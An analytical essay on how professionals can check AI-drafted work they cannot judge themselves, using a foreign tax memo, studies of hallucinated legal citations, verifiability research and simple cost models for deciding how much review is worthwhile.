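# Checking AI work you cannot judge yourself: the double-checking dilemma in professional use

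## The dilemma: answering for work you cannot check

Lawyers, accountants, doctors and engineers now use language models to draft work for which they remain personally answerable. A draft takes minutes to produce, but checking it can take much longer, and sometimes the professional lacks the knowledge to check it at all. The double-checking dilemma is the argument that a professional in this position can use the tool safely or profitably, but not both.

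Suppose an accountant has a client who is about to sell his shares in a foreign company, and she needs to know how the company's home country will tax the sale. She does not know that country's tax law and cannot read its language, so she asks a model for a memo. Two minutes later she has four pages of good professional English, with a conclusion that the gain is taxable at a stated rate, a calculation of the tax, three statutory provisions cited by number and a paragraph on filing deadlines.

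She can correct the memo's spelling, redo its arithmetic, and confirm on the country's official law site that the three provisions exist. But she cannot tell whether they are the provisions that govern this sale. The country may have a special rule for foreign sellers, or an exemption for shares the owner has held long enough, and if the memo omits it, nothing in the four pages will show that it is missing.

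Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules on AI in legal work, makes the same distinction for lawyers. A lawyer can check a fabricated citation against the record, but Williams argues that the only way to find a missing authority is to redo the work. That is slightly too strong, because a lawyer who has argued the same point before will notice at once that the leading case is absent. She notices because she has done the work before, and the accountant has no such experience to draw on.

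### Reading, plausibility and independent checks

She can infer very little about the memo's accuracy from the quality of its English. A language model builds its answer by repeatedly predicting a plausible next fragment of text. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), a paper on AI mistakes in legal practice, contrasts this with a database of verified authorities, which some lawyers sanctioned by courts over invented cases believed they were using. Many current systems also search for documents and run calculations before they answer, which helps. But they still produce the wording by the same process, which can give a false sentence the same grammar and assured tone as a true one.

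People use the word "checking" for at least three different activities. Reading the memo through catches faults visible in the text, such as two paragraphs that contradict each other. A plausibility check compares the memo with what the reader already expects. The accountant would question a stated tax rate of 90 percent, for example, because she knows roughly what such taxes are elsewhere. An independent check tests the output against something other than the model's own statements, such as a source, a calculation, a second expert or the outcome. An hour with a tax adviser in that country would qualify, but asking the same model whether it is sure would not. The tax authority's eventual assessment would also qualify, but it would arrive after the client had sold.

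She is looking for material errors, which are mistakes large enough to change a decision or cause a loss, such as a missed exemption but not a misspelt ministry name. A reviewer's detection rate is the share of material errors they find. An output's verification cost is the time, skill and money it takes to find out whether the output is correct.

### The argument

With those terms the dilemma fits into four premises and a conclusion.

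1. The professional answers for the result, whoever or whatever drafted it.
2. The output contains material errors often enough to matter.
3. An independent check costs about as much as doing the work, or needs expertise that the professional lacks.
4. A weaker check gives little assurance.
5. So the tool is either unsafe or of little use to her.

Suppose the accountant wants to use her memo. Given the first two premises, she cannot simply forward it. If she gets an independent check, by the third premise she either loses the savings she hoped for or has to pay someone who can do the check for her. If she settles for a careful read, by the fourth premise she knows roughly as much about whether the memo is right as she did before, and she puts her name to something that may cost her client money.

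The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold for the same task. That condition is hard to meet because "often enough", "about as much" and "little assurance" are matters of degree. The argument could hold for a foreign tax memo but not for a spreadsheet formula.

Yuvaraj (2025) describes a closely related problem in *The Verification-Value Paradox*. He argues that any gain in efficiency from AI in legal practice brings a correspondingly greater need to verify the output by hand, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. He reasons that as lawyers trust AI more, its mistakes harm clients more, and checking matters more. In a plain-language summary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls this a hypothesis. A critic writing in Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) complained that it rests on no fresh, robust empirical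 evidence. The complaint is fair, and it applies equally to the five lines above, which show only what would follow if the premises were true. Each premise needs its own kind of evidence.

The evidence for the first premise comes from professional rules. The American Institute of CPAs counts artificial intelligence among the "tools" that its tax standards have covered since January 2024. The Tax Adviser's *Technology and tax standards* explains that a member may reasonably rely on a tool, but that relying on a chatbot's answer without review is not reasonable, and the member remains responsible for the answer. In June 2026 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) told tax practitioners that they keep full responsibility for AI-assisted work and must verify its facts, citations and calculations, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*.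 British advisers also remain responsible for the work they produce, as the magazine Tax Adviser reported after seven professional bodies updated their guidance in January 2026. The IRS expects practitioners to understand the tax law as well as the software. Its guidance concerns US federal tax, but if the same expectation applied to a memo on foreign tax, the accountant might need to consult a local adviser before using AI at all.

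Measured error rates bear on the second premise. Williams cites tests in which general-purpose models answered 58 to 82 percent of case-law queries incorrectly, and commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17 to 33 percent. Those tests used older systems, so they are weak evidence of how often a model of late 2026 gets a tax memo wrong. She also needs to know more than the error rate. Williams separates how often a failure occurs, how severe it is, and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm, and finds that existing studies of legal AI measure only the first. A tool that rarely errs can still satisfy the premise if one of its errors could lead to a large tax bill.

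The third premise is about the resources that checking takes. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an early paper on language models in legal practice, proposes weighing the resources needed to verify a text against those needed to write it the traditional way. Testing the premise requires timing people on the same task with and without the tool, including the time they spend checking. The Tax Adviser's contributors concede that a member who has to verify every result may get no real benefit from the tool. The management scholar Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *On Working with Wizards*, found no factual errors in several pieces of AI work in fields he knew well. He added that checking every detail sometimes takes far less time than doing the work, sometimes a lot more, and is sometimes beyond the user. If he is right, nobody can settle the third premise for AI work in general, only for particular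 kinds of task.

For the fourth premise, the useful evidence comes from experiments in which researchers know which outputs are wrong and count how many reviewers catch. Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, describes an October 2026 experiment with 416 participants by researchers at Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute. People working alone caught 36.7 percent of the AI's errors. The tasks covered facts, bias and unsafe actions, so the figure does not apply directly to a professional reading in her own field. Research on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, is also relevant to this premise.

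The dilemma's conclusion may also not follow from its premises. Williams lists five options for a lawyer when verification is expensive: decline the task, do it without the tool, split it and use the tool only on parts where she knows its reliability and can check the result, verify everything despite the expense, or verify what she can and accept the remaining risk. The dilemma treats the memo as a single unit, so it overlooks the option of splitting the task. It also counts accepting the remaining risk as unsafe, but whether that is so depends on how much risk remains and who has agreed to bear it.

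### Costly and impossible

The "or" in the third premise joins two situations that people often confuse. A tax lawyer in the foreign country who received the same four pages could have written them herself. She could find any error in them with an afternoon and her usual sources, so the only question is whether checking would take less time than writing. At worst, she would throw the draft away and lose a few minutes.

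The accountant could spend the same afternoon on the memo, but she couldn't check its conclusion independently without learning the country's tax law. If she didn't use the tool, she would pay a local adviser or turn the work away. "Of little use" therefore means something different for her, because she would compare the tool with an adviser's fee, whereas the tax lawyer would compare it with doing the work herself.

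In the opinion essay *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, Stein describes two problems for non-experts. They may not know what a good answer looks like, so they cannot judge how good theirs is. Or an error may show no sign that they could recognise, so nothing prompts them to look for it. Experts can compare the output with their own standards. Stein thinks this safeguard, which many everyday users lack, makes over-trust among experts dangerous but somewhat limited.

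Evidence about one case does not necessarily apply to the other. A trial in which experienced lawyers save time even after checking would count against the dilemma for them, but not for the accountant. Likewise, an experiment in which laypeople miss most errors does not show that specialists would miss them. The remedies also differ, because a faster way to look up sources helps the expert directly, whereas the accountant needs either someone else to judge the work or evidence that she can judge herself.

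Someone may also be able to check only parts of a document. The accountant knows enough about tax to ask about residence, holding periods and treaties in a sale like this one. She can easily check the arithmetic and can confirm in a few minutes that the provisions exist, but she cannot tell that an exemption is missing.

When staff cannot check AI work themselves, organisations can pass it to someone who can, but the check may be time-consuming. In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, which draws on a panel discussion with people from industry, Tate and Yang describe staff who generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, in fields where they lack expertise, and send it to a specialist who then spends hours reading and rewriting it. By their rough estimate, the author of a document used to do about 80 percent of the work and the reviewer 20, and these proportions have now reversed.

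### The double bind and the verification burden

The problem predates language models. In 1985 David Woods, then at the Westinghouse Research and Development Center, described a hypothetical computer consultant whose builders aim for solutions that are usually correct. The user enters data, receives a solution, perhaps asks for an explanation, and then accepts or overrides the solution. *Cognitive Technologies* points out that the user remains responsible for the outcome but may have the authority to overrule the machine only in principle. Users who can only accept or reject the output risk always finding a reason to reject it, or never overriding it because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. Woods called this the responsibility-authority double bind. He contrasted it with referral to a human specialist, where people generally hand over authority and responsibility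 together.

Woods then asked how a user could filter out the bad solutions. The user might notice that an answer looks odd for this type of problem, remember that the machine usually fails in this situation, or solve the problem herself and compare. The first two are plausibility checks, and both require experience. The third is an independent check, but it takes as much work as doing the task without the machine. Woods also raised early versions of premises 3 and 4 as questions, writing that researchers knew very little about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions or what level of expertise they need to do it.

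He thought designers who assumed an incompetent user were almost always wrong, since person and machine usually have partial and overlapping expertise. That describes the accountant fairly well, but it is less comforting than it sounds, because the memo's most expensive possible error lies outside the expertise she shares with the machine.

*Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (Feigh, 2026) discusses Woods's double bind as it applies to generative AI. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, defines the verification burden as the time and mental energy people spend working out whether AI output is accurate and appropriate. At a deeper level, she writes, it is the effort of trying to regain authority over work they have partly delegated but are still responsible for. She compares checking AI output to supervising a very fast and polished intern who delivers good and bad work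 in the same confident voice and gives few clues about where to look.

The burden has three parts in her account. The first is cognitive. A writer generally knows when a draft is finished, but a checker is looking for errors that may not exist, without knowing where they would be or what kind, and so has no obvious place to stop. An accountant who has confirmed three provisions may not know whether to look for a fourth. The second is time, since each error found starts a new round of correction and rechecking. The third is motivation, because an hour of checking may find nothing wrong. Woods's user could only accept or reject the output, while Feigh's worker can also edit, question and recheck it, and much of the old dilemma now takes the form of this extra work.

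That holds for people who can do the labour. Feigh notes that the burden grows when AI helps someone produce work beyond their ability to evaluate. She also writes that the studies she reviews do not establish a universal verification "tax". She judges productivity by whether the whole workflow, person and tool together, produces trustworthy work with fewer resources overall.

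## What makes an output checkable

The dilemma's third premise conflicts with the common claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one. For some tasks, checking is far easier, and computer scientists can explain exactly why.

### Slow to find, quick to check

Suppose a drawing has 60 points and 150 lines, each joining two points, and the task is to colour every point red, green or blue so that no line has the same colour at both ends. There are 3^60 ways to assign the colours, which is about 4 followed by 28 zeros. Cleverer methods skip most of them, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every such drawing. Checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each of the 150 lines once.

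Computer scientists call the drawing a graph. The finished colouring is a certificate, meaning evidence supplied with an answer that makes the answer quick to check. Graph colouring belongs to a large class of problems called NP, in which every "yes" answer has a certificate. "Quick" here means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Graph colouring is also NP-complete, so anyone who found a quick method for solving it could use that method to solve every other problem in NP quickly.

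A valid colouring proves that the graph can be coloured, but a faulty one shows only that this attempt failed. Nobody knows of a type of short certificate that would prove, for every graph without a valid colouring, that none exists.

By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerned maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. According to the conjecture, if a quantity computed from the map's derivatives, called the Jacobian determinant, is the same nonzero number everywhere, a second polynomial map can always undo the first. To check a proposed counterexample, a reader computes the determinant and then looks for two different inputs that give the same output, because no map can undo that. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the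 Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this one is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. If the conjecture had been true, no single example could have shown it, and a mathematician or a proof-checking program would have had to go through a whole proof.

### When an explanation helps

A tax memo gives reasons for its answer, but such reasons often don't establish that the answer is correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) explains this failure by examining why AI explanations so rarely improve human decisions. In the experiments it reviews, an AI makes a recommendation, sometimes with an explanation, and a person decides. The goal is complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation contributes to this only so far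 as it lets the person verify the recommendation.

Their main example is a maze. If the AI states only that a route to the exit exists, someone has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the route, she can follow it with a finger to see whether it crosses a wall, and she only has to solve the mazes where the drawn route fails.

An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful if the person using it can tell when it is right. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 80 percent of the time working with an AI that is right 10 percent of the time. If she always recognizes the AI's correct answers, she can accept those and solve the rest herself. Their combined accuracy is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82 percent. With an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, it would be 98 percent. These figures hold only if checking takes no time or effort and is never mistaken, and if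 she does no worse than usual on the problems the AI gets wrong, all of which is doubtful in professional work.

Fok and Weld compared their theory with earlier experiments in a table of 29 entries, each pairing a study with a task, such as predicting apartment prices or answering trivia questions. In 21 entries, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer, and complementary performance did not appear. It did appear in all five entries where the explanation allowed verification, which were the maze task and four question-answering tasks. The remaining three entries look like exceptions, because the teams did better than either the person or the AI alone even though the explanation did not let people verify the answer. But teams that saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also did better, so the explanations may have added nothing.

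There are reasons to doubt such a clean split. Fok and Weld themselves classified which explanations allowed verification, after the results were public. Mazes and trivia also differ from loan decisions and sepsis treatment in ways other than whether the explanations can be verified. The table is also dated, since it stops in 2023 and many of its entries concern systems that scored applicants or sorted reviews. A model of late 2026 can attach a quotation, a source or a calculation to its answer, which those systems mostly could not.

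The most common explanation in the table is feature importance, which for text usually means highlighting the words that most influenced the model. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects and the engaging theme, although the review ends by calling the film terrible. Even if the highlights accurately show what influenced the model, the reader still has to read the whole review to find out whether the answer is right. In another example, the question is where Einstein was born, and the AI uses the same kind of display to highlight the words "born in Ulm" in a trusted source, which settles the question.

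Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation is faithful to the model's actual reasoning. A list of every weight in a large linear model would be faithful but useless to the person deciding. If someone guesses an answer and then proves it, the proof is as valid as any other, even though it misleads readers about how she found the answer.

Whether a piece of evidence works as a certificate also depends on the reader. Fok and Weld draw on research by Laughlin and Adamopoulos into how one member of a group convinces the others that an answer is correct. The group needs a shared language or mathematical system and enough information to reach a solution. Members who could not solve the problem must know enough to recognise the solution, and the member who solved it needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. A local lawyer might confirm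 the tax rate in a minute from a paragraph of the foreign statute. The accountant cannot read it, and even in translation she might miss that an ordinary-looking word has a special legal meaning.

### Where checking is as hard as doing

With a small change to the maze, a route no longer proves the answer correct. Suppose there are three exits and the question is which is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that a route to the recommended exit would not help much, but that the shortest routes to all three would. Even then, the reader would have to trust that each route was the shortest, because measuring the routes she is given cannot rule out a shorter one that the AI left out.

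"No exemption applies to this sale" has the same form. It covers every exemption in the country's law, so one that applies is enough to refute it, but confirming it takes a search. Checking may even take longer than the original research, because a careful reviewer has to search the law and also work out where the author has already looked. The task is easier if the country collects its exemptions in one closed list. The memo could then give a reason for rejecting each entry, and the reviewer would know when she had finished.

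Some questions have no agreed answer. Two good tax lawyers can read the same statute and facts and disagree about whether restructuring before a sale would be prudent. A reviewer can confirm the facts and look for gaps in the reasoning, but after that she can only compare her own judgement with the author's.

The outcome of a forecast eventually becomes known, usually after the decision, and it can reveal less than people expect. Fok and Weld describe two loan applicants with identical records, one of whom repays while the other defaults. An AI that called both good risks was right once and wrong once, although it had the same grounds each time. Likewise, if a memo gives a 70 percent chance that the authority will accept a valuation, one rejection does not show that the estimate was bad. Judging that would take a long record of similar estimates.

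Economists studied this difficulty in markets for services long before language models. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them, unless she pays for more information. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the organ was diseased. They were writing about dishonest sellers, but the buyer is in the same position when the error is honest.

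A tax memo can be a credence good. If it misses an exemption, the client pays the tax, the authority accepts the money, and nobody has a reason to look again. An audit may expose the opposite mistake, claiming an exemption that does not exist, but perhaps only years later. The outcome is therefore more likely to reveal underpaid tax than overpaid tax. Clients have always been in this position with their accountants, and an accountant is in it too when she relies on a model for foreign law.

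### The accountant's memo, part by part

The accountant can check only parts of her memo. The table sets out what would settle each part, and who could do it.

| Part of the memo | What would settle it | Who could do that |
|---|---|---|
| The arithmetic | Recalculating from the memo's figures | The accountant, in minutes |
| The three provisions exist | The official law site | The accountant, in minutes |
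| The filing deadline and the general tax rate | The tax authority's current guidance | The accountant, if she can find it in a language she reads |
| The provisions mean what the memo claims | The text of the law | A local lawyer, or the accountant with a translation and some risk |
| They govern this sale | Applying the law to the client's facts | A local adviser |
| No exemption or special rule is missing | A fresh search, or long experience of such sales | A local adviser |
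| The authority will agree on an unclear point | The eventual assessment | Nobody before the sale |

### What catches the errors in court filings

Court filings show these differences well in practice because opponents have a motive to check them and judges publish what they find. The main kinds of error are invented cases, false quotations, misdescribed real cases, and omitted authorities.

An invented case is the easiest error to catch. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, two lawyers had cited at least six decisions that did not exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such rulings, records that they submitted copies of the opinions when the court challenged them. The copies looked like independent proof, but ChatGPT had written them as well as inventing the cases.

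A lookup in an independent database would have exposed the fakes. The nonprofit Free Law Project offers a free lookup through CourtListener, its archive of court opinions, and a service for developers that compares whole briefs with more than 18 million citations (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Researchers can run this sort of check on a huge scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented.

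A successful lookup proves that a case exists, but a failed one may only mean that the database has a gap. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether AI systems could find errors planted in excerpts from real appellate briefs. The database CourtListener returned nothing for 132 of the genuine citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9 percent of these, while GPT-5, which more often searched elsewhere, wrongly flagged 25 percent. A name search can also make an invented case look real, because judges name invented cases in the rulings that condemn them. The research service Lexis puts a notice on decisions that refer to unverifiable citations, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

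A reviewer needs the text of the opinion and a word search to catch a false quotation. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a GPT-5 agent with search tools found 95.2 percent of the quotations they had altered but only 52.8 percent of the wrong page references, largely because many page numbers are available only in paid databases. A word search would miss some misquotations. Above the Law, a legal news site, describes a lawyer whose AI tool attributed the word "mockery" to the Supreme Court's *Bostock* opinion, when it came from other cases cited alongside it.

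Someone has to read a real case to find out whether a brief misdescribes it. In a Delaware dispute, a law firm's brief contained invented quotations and false statements of law. The lawyers filed a corrected version the day after their opponents pointed this out. Vice Chancellor Lori Will found that they had deleted the quotation marks and kept the false statements (*Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, 2026). The corrected brief still cited *Perconti* for the idea that fiduciaries' financial interests usually align with those of the entities they serve. *Perconti* is a real case, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) lists the sanctions opinion that followed in November among its sources.

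*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) suggests one way such errors arise. Models read a passage that cited a case and chose from a list what the cited court had held. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. The models could answer "none of these", but six general-purpose language models still picked a holding in 38 to 86 percent of those items. These were mostly inexpensive models on low reasoning settings, so a stronger one might do better. But a model that behaves this way will put a real, plausible citation where the right one is missing, and nothing in the draft will show the substitution.

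AI checkers can find many misdescribed cases, but they also raise false alarms. The GPT-5 agent that Liu and colleagues tested caught 83.2 percent of these cases. Across all error types, only 40.8 percent of the passages it flagged contained a planted error, so more than half of the warnings a lawyer followed up would have been false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Code raised fewer false alarms, with 76.1 percent of its flags correct, but it found only 62.8 percent of the errors.

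Looking up citations does not reveal an authority that was left out. Hicks describes tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a case, can catch a decision that is no longer good law, but for a dropped argument Hicks can recommend only a lawyer who knows the client and the case. Omitted authorities also fall outside the categories researchers use to count errors. Liu and colleagues sort citation errors into five types, and Pfefferkorn describes Charlotin's categories as fabricated cases, false quotes, misrepresentations and outdated law.

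### Whether subtler errors are replacing invented cases

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, though Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, and stood at 117 partway through the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, but some lawyers suspect that harder-to-spot errors are replacing invented cases.

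Part of the fall comes from late reporting. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390 cases, 944 of them from before 2026. Jukka Ruohonen counted 719 entries in mid-December 2025 for Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026), so the total for those years has since grown by 225. At the pace of early 2026, the rest of December would account for about 80 of these, so Charlotin probably logged around 145 decisions late.

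The same thing is happening now. The legal-data company Vaquill recorded 2,184 cases on 10 October. Charlotin had added 150 more by 23 November, of which at most 117 could be fourth-quarter decisions, so at least 33 were older. If rulings had continued at the first quarter's pace, he would have logged about 250 more for the period since July than he has. A backlog like last December's would account for a little over half of that gap. The fall is probably partly real, but likely much smaller than it appears in the quarterly figures.

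It is also hard to attribute all of the drop in rulings to better models. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and measured the share of citations that were invented or had the wrong case name. The rate fell from around 25 percent in the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23 percent in a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57 percent in GPT-5.1. Their data end in late 2025, so they don't show whether the models of 2026 improved. Lawyers may also have started looking up their citations, or judges may have grown tired of writing about false ones. A count of rulings cannot separate these explanations, and nobody knows how many filings were written with AI.

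The best evidence that errors are becoming subtler comes from judges. In February 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit wrote that the problem now often takes the form of "false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases" (quoted in Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026). *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), by two litigators, describes opponents' briefs with genuine citations but arguments unrelated to the record. Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters then in Charlotin's database (42 percent) involved a real authority cited for a point it does not support.

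That 42 percent is a single snapshot, so it cannot show a trend. Misrepresented cases are also not new, since Charlotin lists seven in *Mata* itself, next to ten fabricated ones. If the number of fabricated cases halved while the number of misrepresented ones stayed level, judges would see a larger share of misrepresented cases. The evidence fits that possibility as well as it fits misrepresented cases replacing fabricated ones.

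Undetected errors make the question harder. With a few exceptions, the database covers rulings in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, and a court is more likely to notice a nonexistent case than a misread one. Courts sometimes miss invented cases too. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, reports that a Georgia judge sided with a party whose citations were apparently fake, and that an appeals panel later vacated the order. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a Kansas federal court did not determine whether a plaintiff's brief contained invented material, but Charlotin's own checking software found at least two inventions and several misrepresentations in it.

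To find out whether misdescriptions of cases are rising, researchers would have to sample filings at random each quarter, including ones nobody challenged, and read every case cited in them. To count omissions, they would have to research each filing's legal questions from scratch.

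## When checking costs more than it saves

A check can find errors and still not be worth making. If reviewing a memo takes an hour and catches a mistake in one memo out of fifty, each mistake caught takes fifty hours of review. The review is worthwhile only if a mistake would do more harm than losing those fifty hours. The dilemma's third premise compares checking with doing the work by hand, but a professional also has to compare it with using the draft unchecked.

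### The cost of a draft, checked and unchecked

Let g be the minutes it takes to get the draft, v the minutes it takes to check it, and p the chance that the draft contains a material error. Let d be the chance that the reviewer catches such an error, r the minutes it takes to repair an error she finds, and L the loss from an error she misses. L is also in minutes, so lost money is counted as the time the professional would need to earn it.

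Someone who uses the draft unchecked spends g and, with probability p, suffers the loss:

unchecked cost = g + pL

Someone who checks it also spends v. With probability pd there is an error and she finds it, which costs her r. With probability p(1 − d) there is an error and she misses it, which costs L:

checked cost = g + v + pdr + p(1 − d)L

The second cost is lower than the first only if

v < pd(L − r)

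The right-hand side is the chance of catching an error multiplied by what catching it saves.

Suppose the foreign tax memo takes 10 minutes to get and has a 20 percent chance of containing a material error. An error takes 90 minutes to repair if someone finds it and wastes 600 minutes if nobody does. In an hour, a tax specialist in the foreign country finds 70 percent of material errors and the accountant finds 20 percent. The specialist would take 240 minutes to write the memo by hand and would make a material error 5 percent of the time. These numbers are illustrative.

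| Way of working | Calculation | Expected cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist checks for 60 minutes | 10 + 60 + 12.6 + 36 | 118.6 |
| Nobody checks | 10 + 120 | 130 |
| Accountant checks for 60 minutes | 10 + 60 + 3.6 + 96 | 169.6 |
| Specialist checks for 200 minutes | 10 + 200 + 12.6 + 36 | 258.6 |
| Specialist writes the memo by hand | 240 + 30 | 270 |

The specialist's one-hour check is slightly better than no check. The accountant's is about 40 minutes worse than no check, because she also spends an hour but catches far fewer errors. If the specialist needed 200 minutes to find the same errors, using the tool would save her only 11.4 minutes compared with writing the memo herself.

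Using the memo unchecked takes up less than half as many hours as writing it by hand because a loss of ten hours is small. Once L exceeds about 26 hours, unchecked use takes up more hours than the specialist's handwork, and the loss from a missed exemption on a large share sale could easily be greater than that.

A larger loss also makes the accountant's own check worthwhile. If L is 100 hours, her check reduces the expected total time from 1,210 minutes to 1,033.6. But an hour of the specialist's time would reduce it to 442.6, so she would do better to have the specialist check the memo than to reread it herself.

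Suppose a better model makes a material error in only 2 percent of memos. With the original ten-hour loss, unchecked use takes an average of 22 minutes per memo, and the specialist's check raises that to about 75. Her check saves time only if a missed error would waste more than about 73 hours, and the accountant's only if it would waste more than about 250. At $200 an hour, 73 hours is roughly $14,600. A tax error on a share sale might well cost more than that, but an error in the summary of an internal meeting probably would not. At this error rate, routine checking is no longer worthwhile for most everyday documents.

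Manufacturers have long used a similar rule. Baudin (2017) describes a threshold that the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986, the defect rate above which a factory should switch from inspecting nothing to inspecting every item. The threshold depends on the cost of inspecting an item relative to the cost of letting a defective one through. The inequality above gives much the same rule if the inspector finds every defect and repairs take no time. Under those assumptions, if a check takes 60 minutes and a missed defect loses 600, she should inspect whenever more than 10 percent of items are defective.

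The formula omits false alarms. As *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, unless false alarms are limited or penalized, a reviewer could detect every error by rejecting everything. Suppose the specialist wrongly suspects one sound memo in ten and spends an hour finding out that it was fine. That adds 4.8 minutes to her average time per memo, over 40 percent of the 11.4 minutes her check was saving.

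### How long a check should last

A reviewer can also stop early. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which each minute has the same chance of finding an error, if one remains. Another minute is worth spending if its chance of finding an error, multiplied by the time that finding it would save, is more than a minute. The longer she checks, the less likely it is that an undiscovered error remains, so at some point she should stop.

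If a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error and ten to repair it, and would lose 600 minutes by missing it, she should not check at all when the error rate is below about 0.85 percent. Above that rate, she should check until the chance that she has missed an error falls to about 0.85 percent. A better model whose error rate is still above that threshold therefore lets her stop checking sooner, but doesn't make her finished work more accurate.

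On the same assumptions, the specialist who finds 70 percent of errors in an hour should spend only about 36 minutes on the memo. The total time she could expect to lose would fall from 118.6 minutes to 113.5, although she would miss more errors. For the accountant, no check of any length would save time if the loss were ten hours.

That last result is too pessimistic, because the accountant is more likely to find errors early in her check. She checks the arithmetic and the provisions first, and rereading after that finds little. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this pattern: early checks catch the obvious errors, and finding the rest requires recalculation, outside sources or an expert. Suppose her first ten minutes find 15 percent of material errors and the other fifty find only 5 percent more. With the ten-minute check, the total time would be 124.7 minutes, less than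 with no check. The other fifty minutes of checking would save only about five minutes.

All of this requires her to know the error rate, at least roughly. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks the model is ten times more reliable than it is can save about 12 minutes of checking per task but lose 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. One who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only about seven minutes. Lijo tested the effect with an AI reviewer that checked figures in business briefs. When he understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment shows how a wrong belief about the error rate can make work both quicker and worse, though it is not direct evidence about human reviewers.

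### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj's paradox is mainly a claim about v, the time checking takes. He starts from two flaws in the technology. Models reproduce patterns from their training data, but nothing in their structure ties the output to the facts, and lawyers cannot see how a model reached its answer. He thinks neither flaw will disappear soon and that tools built for lawyers share both.

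He then adds lawyers' duties to act with honesty and integrity and not to mislead a court, and concludes that they must exhaustively verify anything a model produces. Automated checkers do not relieve lawyers of this work, since the checkers may have the same flaws as the model. The tool's value is therefore what it saves minus the cost of manual verification. Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* quotes his conclusion that in most cases the value added will not justify that cost.

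In the formula, the duty to verify rules out unchecked use, however much time it seems to save. Exhaustive verification means a detection rate close to 1 and probably a much longer check. If the specialist found every error but took 240 minutes, she would spend 268 minutes in total, compared with 270 by hand, and Yuvaraj would be right that the tool had almost no value for her.

Above the Law gives an example in which AI does ten hours' worth of legal research and returns 25 citations. A lawyer then has to confirm that each case exists and supports the point, which could take eight hours or more by the article's estimate. That is about 19 minutes per case, which seems reasonable for reading an opinion. A careful lawyer researching by hand would also have read those cases as part of the ten hours. On these figures, AI saves her only the searching, which is two hours at most.

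The critic in Slaw doubts that lawyers are so careful. He writes that many litigators rely on case summaries or copy citations from old filings without reading the decisions. If so, the table's 5 percent error rate for manual work is too low, and AI looks better by comparison. He also complains that Yuvaraj has no time-and-motion study showing that checking AI research takes longer than checking other research.

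The critic also argues that lawyers already verify everything, including memos by junior colleagues. If a partner would spend an hour reviewing the memo whoever wrote it, using AI does not add that hour. But a partner reviewing a junior's memo usually relies on the junior having read the sources. If a model replaces the junior, someone still has to read them.

The critic's claim that a draft of "60% quality" saves meaningful time is less convincing. If "60% quality" means the draft always contains a material error, the specialist's time with a one-hour check rises to 313 minutes, more than writing the memo by hand. A legally sound draft could save a lot of time even if it is clumsy, but a well-written draft that gets the law wrong may save none.

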